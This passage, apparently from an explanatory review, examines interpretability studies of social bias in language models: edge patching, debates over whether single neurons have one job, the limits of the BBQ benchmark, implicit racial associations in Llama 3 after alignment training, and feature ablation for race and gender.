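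| Llama-3 8B | top 1% | −35.60% | −20.69% | −53.98% | 101,349 |
| | random | −9.88% | −18.97% | −50.44% | 303,301 |

The top edges reduced the bias score two to four times as much as the random ones, which is the study's best evidence that EAP found something relevant. In the Llama models, patching 10% of the edges reduced the bias about as much as patching 1% (27.0% versus 26.4% in Llama-2, and 35.4% versus 35.6% in Llama-3). Replacing "liberals" with "abc" can remove only the part of the score that depends on the identity, so the top 1% of edges may already account for nearly all of that part.

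The intervention also badly damaged the models. After random patching, GPT-2's perplexity rose by more than 1.5 million. That is far worse than giving all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a perplexity of 50,257. As with the damaged version of Vicuna-7B, the lower bias score may just reflect damage to the model, as Prama and colleagues partly concede.

The researchers conclude that the bias shares pathways with general language ability. By their own criterion, this would require the top edges to do more damage than the random ones. But perplexity rose less with the top edges in every comparison, and the results on CoLA and HellaSwag were mixed. The experiment shows that these models can't tolerate such large interventions, not that the bias edges matter more for language than other active edges do. Some of the perplexity figures also look unreliable.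 When the researchers patched the top 5% of edges, the increases for GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 and Llama-3 were 24,092.63, 35,092.63 and 47,092.63. All three end in 092.63, which would be very unlikely if they were independent measurements.

Chandna and colleagues found that patching edges did less damage to the two larger models than to GPT-2 Small. On the simple nationality prompts, patching 400 edges in GPT-2 Small reduced the bias by 36%, but performance fell by 23% on CoLA and by 20% on recognising names of people and places. In Llama-2, patching 3,000 edges on the "As expected" prompts reduced the bias by 35% and changed the results on both tasks by only 0.01%. GPT-2 Large became 71% less biased on the "As expected" prompts, but 9% more biased on the simple ones. They describe a fundamental trade-off between reducing bias and preserving ability, but their Llama-2 result is an exception.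 They don't report patching random edges for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss in GPT-2 Small comes from patching the bias edges in particular.

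## Whether a single neuron has one job

Researchers look for bias in edges or learned features partly because single neurons seem to do several unrelated things. If most neurons had only one job, a developer could read what each neuron does, find those tied to a stereotype and switch them off with little risk to other abilities. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons do have one job and that his field had misread the contrary evidence, which he had helped produce. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

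### Why the field moved to learned features

The best-known example of a neuron with more than one job came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to the original description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues presented it in 2020 as mixing unrelated concepts. They also showed a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" across those neurons for later neurons to read back, and this became the first example of superposition.

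Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in output for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

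If a network combines unrelated concepts in the same neurons more or less at random, reading those neurons one by one reveals little. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A contributor to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread recalls considering superposition the most important open problem in the field, and says learned features have brought very significant progress on it. Zvi reports in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* that Anthropic later applied sparse autoencoders to Claude Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and again found neurons harder to interpret than features.

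Learned features also had problems. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text or to text with no logical connection to the label. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on the benchmark AxBench. They also lose information, as happened when a team inserted a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best available sparse autoencoders usually damages a model's predictions at least as much as that dictionary did. Studying neurons avoids this damage because they are already part of the model.

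### The case for readable neurons

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it ignores a dobermann's face and a snail's shell. These images are better evidence than the original ones, because nobody would predict a response to a pool table from the description "cats and cars". In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Its output is a single number, so a later component that reads only this neuron can't distinguish a cat from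 a car.

He also withdraws the example of superposition. No later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored "car", and he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

Cammarata's strongest argument comes from comparing networks of different sizes. With fewer neurons, each neuron should respond to more unrelated concepts if superposition is at work, or to a broader but still coherent category if neurons generalise. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the neurons generalise. In small versions one neuron covers many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons cover specific cars. The last layer of the original model had almost no interpretable neurons. After changing the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, he finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are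 easy to interpret.

A model's architecture affects how easily people can interpret its neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that a new activation function, SoLU, raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what the neuron does from 35% to 60%. But the change may have made other features harder to find, so the increase doesn't guarantee that everything the model represents became easier to interpret.

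In language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from its first meaning into related ones as it learns. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. The newsletter thezvi quotes another of his examples, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses decoded to words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

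The main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit counts neuron poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, so each neuron in a gated model like Qwen3-32B has a positive and a negative pole. The "himself" and "herself" unit that Yu and Ananiadou found in Llama-7B also has two poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

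The percentage of neurons with one job can be lower than the percentage of poles with one job. If 90% of poles had one job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole, and for many of those the two jobs might differ.

### What counts as one job

The jump from 1.7% to 90% drew much of the attention, but as thezvi points out, the two figures don't measure the same thing.

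| Model | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-4's explanation accounts for over half of the variation | 1.7% of neurons |
| Anthropic's model before SoLU | a person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons |
| Anthropic's model with SoLU | a person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 60% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | one main meaning | about 70% of neurons |
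| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | one main job, related offshoots allowed | about 90% of poles |

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The model had not changed since 2023, so the entire rise from 1.7% must come from better tools and a different standard. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, but a different view of what counts as one meaning could change the result much more.

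In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata says in a footnote that the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures depends on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activations are included. He describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with Trump, and one for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he puts the share closer to 97%, based on relatively small samples. He considers the exact figure less important than why several meanings share a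 neuron. He would treat a neuron's two or three meanings as one group of meanings that are similar for the network.

This reply makes the claim hard to refute. Most pairs of topics have something in common, and when nobody can find the link, Cammarata can blame poor tools or a poor explanation. One useful control would be to mix the top examples of several randomly chosen neurons and ask the same raters or AI tools to find a common theme. If they succeeded almost as often as with real neurons, the high percentages would reflect their ability to invent themes more than how the model works.

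Even if every neuron had one job, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition and polysemanticity are separate claims. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream of only 1,600 dimensions, so concepts may overlap in the stream even if they don't overlap in the neurons. Researchers may therefore still need a sparse autoencoder or a probe to find out what the stream holds at a given point.

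Other critics doubt that the essay changes much in practice. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. This estimate is compatible with Cammarata's figures, since a short label for a neuron leaves out how the model combines that neuron with hundreds of thousands of others.

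Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis, and HeadTopics notes that it has not been peer reviewed. Goodfire also has a financial interest in the conclusion. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes the company's work as developing technology to steer the training of models. That business depends on models being understandable, though not on neurons in particular. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive had promoted sparse autoencoders as a way to resolve superposition, so the essay also contradicts an approach the company had backed.

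### Predicting a neuron from its description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic measurements. Cammarata is a coauthor, and Goodfire published the paper on its own website in November. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends every token to only a few of them.

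They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the probability the model typically gives the correct next token would fall by about 6%. So most of what the model does on ordinary text depends on a small fraction of its expert neurons at a time. Because the strongest neurons differ from token to token, the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable.

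The loss is also an average, so it can hide a large effect on a rare decision. Suppose one token in 1,000 is a judgement about a job applicant, and removing the weak activations raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5. The overall loss would rise by 0.0005, which nobody would notice in a total increase of 0.06. Similarly, Bushnaq pointed out that a sparse autoencoder that captured only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features might raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

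Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal influence than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes. This partly answers Nanda's objection, because the method tests whether the model uses a neuron in the same way on a set of texts, rather than whether the texts share a theme. The researchers still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode, and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

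Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each one. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The second model estimated the neuron's output token by token. When the researchers replaced strong activations with these estimates, they recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be restored.
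- From the description, a model wrote new texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the prediction test fairly easy. If a neuron responds to nurses, the description "hospitals" is too broad but would still separate most of its passages from random ones. Passages about doctors or hospital visitors would be a harder test. The 95% accuracy also doesn't show how reliable the predictions would be in ordinary use, where most neurons rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the prediction is wrong 5% of the time for both kinds of passage. Among 1,000 passages, about 51 would be predicted to make the neuron fire, and only about one of those predictions would be correct.

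The simulation is the more demanding test because the estimates must be good enough to restore the model's predictions. But it covers only strong activations, and the 73% is a share of the most damage that could be restored. If that maximum were 80% of the damage, for instance, the estimates would restore about 58% of the total. The new texts show that a description identifies something that activates the neuron very strongly, which is hard to do with a vague label, but they can't show that nothing else activates it.

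All of these results also depend on the texts the researchers used, since a neuron that has one job in web text may have another in unusual input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected. It calls for tests on unusual input such as gibberish, system prompts, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

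### More neurons in larger models

The 92.2% comes from a single model and leaves out part of it. Besides the experts its router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, once the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12% for the same increase in loss.

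inneratom-ai also ran the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the test found the smallest share of neurons that kept the increase in loss within 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token, this share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold.

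| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The falling share means that an auditor can ignore more of the network, but the number of neurons left to examine keeps growing. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because larger models usually have a lower loss, which makes the 2.9% allowance smaller in absolute terms. The test also doesn't measure whether the neurons are readable. Cammarata argues that larger models are easier to read because their neurons have narrower meanings, so 286,000 clear neurons might be easier to work with than 14,000 vague ones. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of his 90% estimate.

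Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look specialised partly because of the router. If it sends mainly legal texts to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in law. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens as when the router did. The post reporting this result does not include the same check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The post is self-published under a pseudonym and invites Goodfire to point out mistakes.

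The post also supports using neurons as a unit of analysis, despite its title. It credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. The choice between neurons and learned features therefore depends on the purpose. Neurons reproduce the model exactly if all of them are included, and two teams studying the same model will examine the same units. Sparse autoencoders lack both advantages but can separate concepts that overlap in the residual stream.

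### Biases that no single neuron carries

A bias can depend on a combination of neurons, even when each one has a clear label. Suppose a CV-ranking model has two useful neurons, one that responds to women's names and one that responds to engineering jobs. If a later component lowers the ranking only when both fire, neither label is enough to identify the bias. Nanda raises a similar worry in Hindustan Times, suggesting that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks.

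Recursive generalization may describe how some stereotypes form. A neuron that first detects nurses could come to respond to women too, because the two often appear together in the training texts. By Cammarata's standard, it would still have one main job and a related secondary one, as the Trump neuron does. The response to women is what someone looking for gender bias needs to find, but a short description of the neuron's strongest activations would probably leave it out.

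A bias can also be spread over many weak activations. Suppose 2,000 neurons each add 0.0005 to the difference between the logits of "reject" and "invite" when an applicant has a certain name. Together they add 1, enough to multiply the odds of rejection by about 2.7. Yet all 2,000 activations could be well outside the ranges where Tigges and colleagues found neurons to be most influential, roughly the top and bottom 3% of their values. An auditor who read the descriptions of all 2,000 neurons might find nothing about applicants.

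Tigges and colleagues' method for removing weak activations could test for this directly. An auditor would give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the name, measure the gap in its decisions, and measure it again with the weakest 92.2% of activations set to zero. If the gap remained, the strong activations would be enough to produce it, and examining the neurons that produce them would be a reasonable next step. If the gap shrank while the model still ranked applicants sensibly by qualifications, weak activations would probably carry part of the bias.

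## Racial bias in models that pass bias benchmarks

Developers usually run a bias benchmark on a model's outputs before anyone examines its neurons. One of the most common is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Gamboa and colleagues used to measure the effect of silencing neurons. Some current models score close to zero on it, where zero means no lean towards stereotypes. A model that scores zero can still have several kinds of bias, and a study of Llama 3 found that the training meant to remove racial bias made one kind stronger.

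### How BBQ turns answers into a score

Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote BBQ's questions by hand, basing each on a documented stereotype. It contains 58,492 questions about nine attributes, including race, age and disability, and about two combinations of attributes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reprints an example in which new members of a book club meet two organisers, aged 78 and 22. The question is who was forgetful. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds a sentence that shows who it was.

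Each version has its own bias score. For disambiguated questions it is

s_dis = 2 × (stereotypical answers / answers that name one of the two people) − 1

The stereotypical answer is correct in half of these questions, so a model that answers them all correctly scores 0. A model that always gives the stereotypical answer scores 1. Gamboa and colleagues used the score for ambiguous questions, which multiplies the same expression by the error rate (1 − accuracy).

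Suppose a model answers 98% of the ambiguous questions correctly and 80% of its errors follow the stereotype. Its score is 0.02 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.012, which looks like no bias even though the errors are lopsided. A very different model can get the same score:

| Model | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 questions | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.012 |
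| B | 40% | 600 | 306 | 294 | 0.012 |

Both models give 12 more stereotypical than anti-stereotypical answers per 1,000 questions, and the score measures this surplus. It is a reasonable estimate of how often a user would encounter a stereotype in questions like these, but it gives little indication of which way model A would lean if it had to name someone.

The formula also caps the score at the error rate, so a model with 99.8% accuracy scores at most 0.002 even if every error follows the stereotype. Once models reach that accuracy, BBQ can hardly distinguish between them.

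### What a score near zero leaves open

Anthropic reports accuracy alongside both bias scores, which can stay low even when accuracy falls. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports bias scores close to zero, but accuracy on the disambiguated questions had dropped over recent versions, from 88% to 81% to 72%. When Opus 4.8 got one of these questions wrong, it almost always answered that the matter could not be determined, although the text contained the answer. Anthropic describes the bias and integrity results for Claude Opus 5, which followed in July 2026, as comparable.

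The bias score counts only answers that name a person, so it leaves out these non-answers. If a model is given 100 disambiguated questions, 50 with a stereotypical correct answer and 50 without, and it answers 36 of each kind correctly and "unknown" to the rest, its accuracy is 72% and its bias score is exactly 0. A model that answered "unknown" mainly when the correct answer contradicted a stereotype would get a positive score, so Opus 4.8 probably did so about equally for both kinds. That is even-handed, but a model that doesn't identify which of two people the text describes as forgetful is less useful, and its bias score doesn't measure how it would answer if it named someone.

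*Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of small models, calls this kind of low bias "vacuous neutrality". The study replaces accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both wrong answers and missed ones, and considers it alongside the bias scores. Parrish and colleagues themselves warn that a low BBQ score does not prove a model unbiased. BBQ's questions have also been public since 2021, so a model may have seen them in training or may recognise them as a test.

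StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the older sentence-comparison benchmarks that several of the neuron studies relied on, have more basic problems. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues audited both in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021) and found many faulty items, including pairs that express no recognisable stereotype and pairs whose sentences differ in more than the group they mention. Chintam and colleagues' best result from retraining selected heads in GPT-2 was a drop of three points on CrowS-Pairs, which is hard to interpret if many of the pairs don't measure a stereotype.

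Researchers can also examine a model's weights to test what a benchmark measures. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) identified the roughly 1% of MLP weights that mattered most for each of ten abilities in Llama-3.1-8B, set them to zero and retested the model. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, depended most on recalling facts and understanding how things in a text relate, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. The study doesn't cover bias benchmarks, but the same method could show how far a BBQ score reflects reading comprehension.

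### Explicit and implicit tests of the same model

Model A in the example can nearly always avoid a stereotype by answering "unknown". *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used a test without that option. It compared the base version of Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) with the version Meta had put through alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

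The 9,232 prompts come in matched pairs. An explicit prompt asks the model to rate from 1 to 5 how much it agrees that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". An implicit prompt lists the two objects and tells the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. Other prompts replace the weapons with words for guilt or unpleasant adjectives. The format comes from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair such words. An unbiased model should reject nearly all the explicit statements. In the implicit test, it must assign one of the two words to "grenade", so it should choose "black" about 50% of the time.

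| Test | Unbiased result | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | about 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | about 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment training made the model reject the stereotype when asked about it but follow it more often when sorting words. Neither test requires access to the model's internals. However, a developer who ran only the explicit test would have concluded that the training had worked.

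The size of the increase is harder to interpret. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so the score measures how consistently the model favours one pairing, not how strongly. A model that gave the stereotypical pairing a probability of 55% on every prompt would score 100%. Base models also follow instructions less reliably, and some of their answers may depend on word order, which would pull the score towards 50%. Alignment training could therefore have exposed an existing association instead of strengthening it. Comparing the logits of the two pairings before and after training would help distinguish these possibilities.

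### Reading "black" as a colour

The explanation seems to be that the aligned model reads "black" as a colour unless the context makes clear that it refers to people. In one version of the implicit test, the prompt told the model to treat black and white purely as colours, and it gave the stereotypical pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the instruction. In another version, names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words, and the figure fell to 38.5%.

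Sun and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside the smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters. They adapted activation patching to ask what a word means to the model. A separate prompt asks whether "something" refers to race or color. The researchers replaced the activation at "something" with the one that the model had computed for "black" or "white" in a word-association prompt. They repeated this with activations from every layer and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed:

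race-blind score = average change in P(color) − average change in P(race)

If a patch raised the probability of "color" by 12 percentage points and lowered that of "race" by 7, the score would be 0.19. A negative score means the activation pushes the answer towards "race".

| Words in the implicit prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| black, white | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| black, white, described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
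| names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, "black" and "white" gave nearly the same result whether or not the prompt called them colours, and the results for the two conditions were strongly correlated across layers (r = 0.944). Names pushed the answer strongly towards race, so the model can represent race when the context is clear.

The results for the base model are weaker evidence. Sun and colleagues interpret its scores near zero to mean that it represents both meanings about equally. But it also scored near zero for names like DeShawn, where the racial meaning should dominate, and for words explicitly described as colours. The simplest explanation is that the base model answers the question about "something" poorly, whatever the researchers paste in. If so, the comparison can't show that alignment training removed awareness of race.

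A second method also suggests that the aligned model represents race less on implicit prompts. The researchers had each of the two 70B models describe its own activations for "black" and "white" in free text, and the aligned model produced 74.4% fewer descriptions related to race on these prompts. However, alignment training may make a model less likely to write about race even when it represents it, which could also explain the difference. Using one model to interpret the activations of both would reduce this problem.

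### Restoring the racial meaning

Sun and colleagues propose that alignment training creates safeguards that respond to the concept of race. An explicit question about race activates the concept, and the safeguards suppress the biased answer. In a word list, the model treats "black" as a colour, so the safeguards don't respond and the word's association with weapons or guilt determines the answer. The paper doesn't identify which components make up the safeguards, so this part of the explanation remains a hypothesis.

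If the hypothesis is right, making the model more aware of race should reduce the bias. To test this, the researchers took the activations for "black" and "white" from the prompt "Race: black and white" and used them to replace the activations for those words in the implicit prompts. In the aligned 8B model, this reduced stereotypical pairings from 97.3% to 71.2% on average. The drop was largest for weapons, from 90% to 57.5%. Replacing activations in early layers worked best, and replacing them from about layer 18 onwards had little effect.

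The result fits the proposed mechanism, but nearly half of the excess over 50% remains. The researchers also don't report inserting activations from a comparable prompt, such as "Color: black and white", so some of the drop could come from replacing the original activations, regardless of what replaced them.

They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples, written by GPT-4o, that interpret ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as references to race. Training only layers 1 to 20 lowered the implicit score from 97.3% to 42.3%, while training only layers 21 to 32 lowered it to 58.7%. The researchers then checked for side effects on their explicit prompts and on 1,080 BBQ questions about Black and white people:

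| Layers trained | Biased, explicit test | Biased, BBQ | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| 1–20 | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| 21–32 | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| All | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

The bias measure counts responses that never answer the question as unbiased, so missing answers could explain some of the improvement in the last two rows, but not much of it in the row for layers 1 to 20. Many of the training examples describe how workplaces disadvantage Black employees, so they teach the model more than the racial meaning of a word. The model may have learned to avoid unfavourable statements about Black people, which would lower all the scores without changing how it reads "black".

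The first row also limits the explanation. The aligned 8B model agreed with 61.1% of the biased explicit statements, compared with only 8.1% for the 70B model, and gave biased answers to nearly half of the BBQ questions. The patching results and both interventions therefore come from a model that fails the explicit tests. The 70B model does far better on those tests, but the only internal evidence for it is the free-text descriptions, so it is unclear whether the same mechanism operates there.

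### Removing the stereotype but keeping the group

Many attempts to reduce bias delete information about the demographic group. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked whether a model can lose a stereotype and still recognise the group. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words to label as Black, White, Asian or Hispanic. Some lists contained names, which had reference labels. Others contained professions such as janitor and engineer, for which no label is right.

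For professions, they measured how far the labels departed from an equal split:

KL = sum over the four groups of p × log(p / 0.25)

Here p is the share of labels that a group receives. An equal split gives 0. The published values imply base-2 logarithms, so the score would be 2 if every label for a profession were the same. The score doesn't depend on which group receives the labels, so calling every engineer White and calling every engineer Black give the same result.

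The researchers used sparse autoencoders to choose 100 features per layer in two ways. The attribution method uses integrated gradients to estimate how much a feature affects the model's answer. The correlation method selects features that are active when a certain group is involved. The researchers then set the chosen features to zero.

| Features removed | Task used to find them | Accuracy on names | Skew for professions |
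|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Attribution | names | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Correlation | names | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| On both lists | names | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Attribution | professions | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Correlation | professions | 81.1% | 1.011 |

Removing the attribution features found with names reduced the skew by 34.2% and lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Removing the features that merely correlated with a group increased the skew. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a model can become more biased when it represents race less. Shan and Mueller recommend against deleting every feature that encodes a group.

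They conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms, but the two measures aren't equally sensitive. Accuracy changes only when an ablation reverses an answer, and a model that is confident about a name can lose much of that confidence and still give the right label. The model has little evidence for its profession labels, so a smaller disturbance can change them. Each profession also received only eight labels, so changing one moves a group's share by 12.5 percentage points. Comparing the changes in logits for both tasks would be a fairer test.

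The result also depends on the format of the answer. The table covers prompts in which the model writes the label after the word. When Shan and Mueller told the model to write the label first, and selected features for that format, every ablation for race lowered accuracy on names and increased the skew. The features with the highest attribution respond to numbers, technical terms and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with competence and competence with certain groups. But because the prompts require lists with dashes and line breaks, some of these features may simply respond to the layout.

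The evidence for gender is stronger because it extends to ordinary sentences. On Winogender, removing attribution features raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6% on sentences where the right answer contradicts an occupational stereotype. The published averages imply that accuracy on the remaining sentences stayed at about 83%, so the gap shrank from roughly 13 points to 3. The other three ways of choosing features, including correlation, did nearly as well, so this benefit doesn't depend on the attribution method. Shan and Mueller report no comparable test for race.

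For education, the ranking of the methods reversed. Removing attribution features made the model's estimates of the degree each profession requires 75.5% less accurate by the KL measure, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost every profession. Removing correlation features improved the estimates by 30.7%. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works for one attribute will work for another.

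### From word lists to decisions

Word-association tests measure associations in language, such as whether a model pairs "grenade" with "black" or "white". A common objection is that nobody uses a language model for this task, and that these associations may have no effect on how a model treats people. Psychologists similarly dispute whether the human version of the test predicts behaviour.

The results for Llama 3 give this objection some support. If the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "grenade" may reflect the colour of weapons, and pairing it with "tragic" may reflect figures of speech. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever produced it. That standard is defensible for text that people will read, but meeting it doesn't show that the model would treat a Black person worse. When the prompts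 contained names, the aligned model matched the negative words with the Black names only 38.5% of the time, so it matched them more often with the white names. Names are also much more common than the bare words "black" and "white" in the text a hiring tool processes.

There is also evidence that hidden associations can affect decisions. Bai, Wang and colleagues developed the word-association prompts that both studies adapted. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), they also had models choose between people and found stereotyped choices. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues changed only the dialect in which a person wrote, and models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs. Associations with the colour black can't explain that result,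 since the prompts never mention race. The experiment shows that models can discriminate without an explicit cue, but it doesn't show that a word-association score predicts which models will do so.

To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure word associations and decisions about matched applicants in the same models and check whether the two rise and fall together. They could also insert the activations from "Race: black and white" while a model ranks CVs, as in realistic hiring tests. If the proposed mechanism is right, the gap between Black and white applicants should shrink. But the gap could also grow, because the change would make race more prominent in a decision where it should play no part. Sun and colleagues also caution that strengthening racial associations may have side effects outside the few tasks they tested.

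## A classifier whose test set hid its use of gender

Sun and colleagues exposed the bias in Llama 3 by asking about it in a different way, but developers often have no such second test. They usually test a classifier on examples set aside from its training data, so any accidental pattern in the training data also appears in the test. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained classifiers on biographies in which gender and profession always coincided, then tried to work out from the classifiers' internals which of the two each one used.

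### Two ways to score 99%

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, which *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes as a dataset of about 400,000 short texts, each labelled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. Marks and colleagues used only professors and nurses. In their training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could predict the labels equally well from profession or gender. They also built a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, and kept it for the final evaluation.

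The researchers built one classifier from Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, and another from Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. They ran each biography through the model and averaged the residual stream after one chosen layer over all tokens. A linear classifier, trained on the male professors and female nurses, then predicted the profession from that average.

On the balanced set, the Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time. An accurate classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time. The two figures also imply how well the classifier would have done on an ordinary test. Let a be its accuracy on the two groups it was trained on and b its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then

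(a + b) / 2 = 0.619 and (a + 1 − b) / 2 = 0.874

which gives a = 99.3% and b = 24.5%. A test set with the same coincidence as the training data would have shown a nearly perfect classifier. For Gemma, the same calculation gives 99.6% and 35.8%.

### Finding and judging the features

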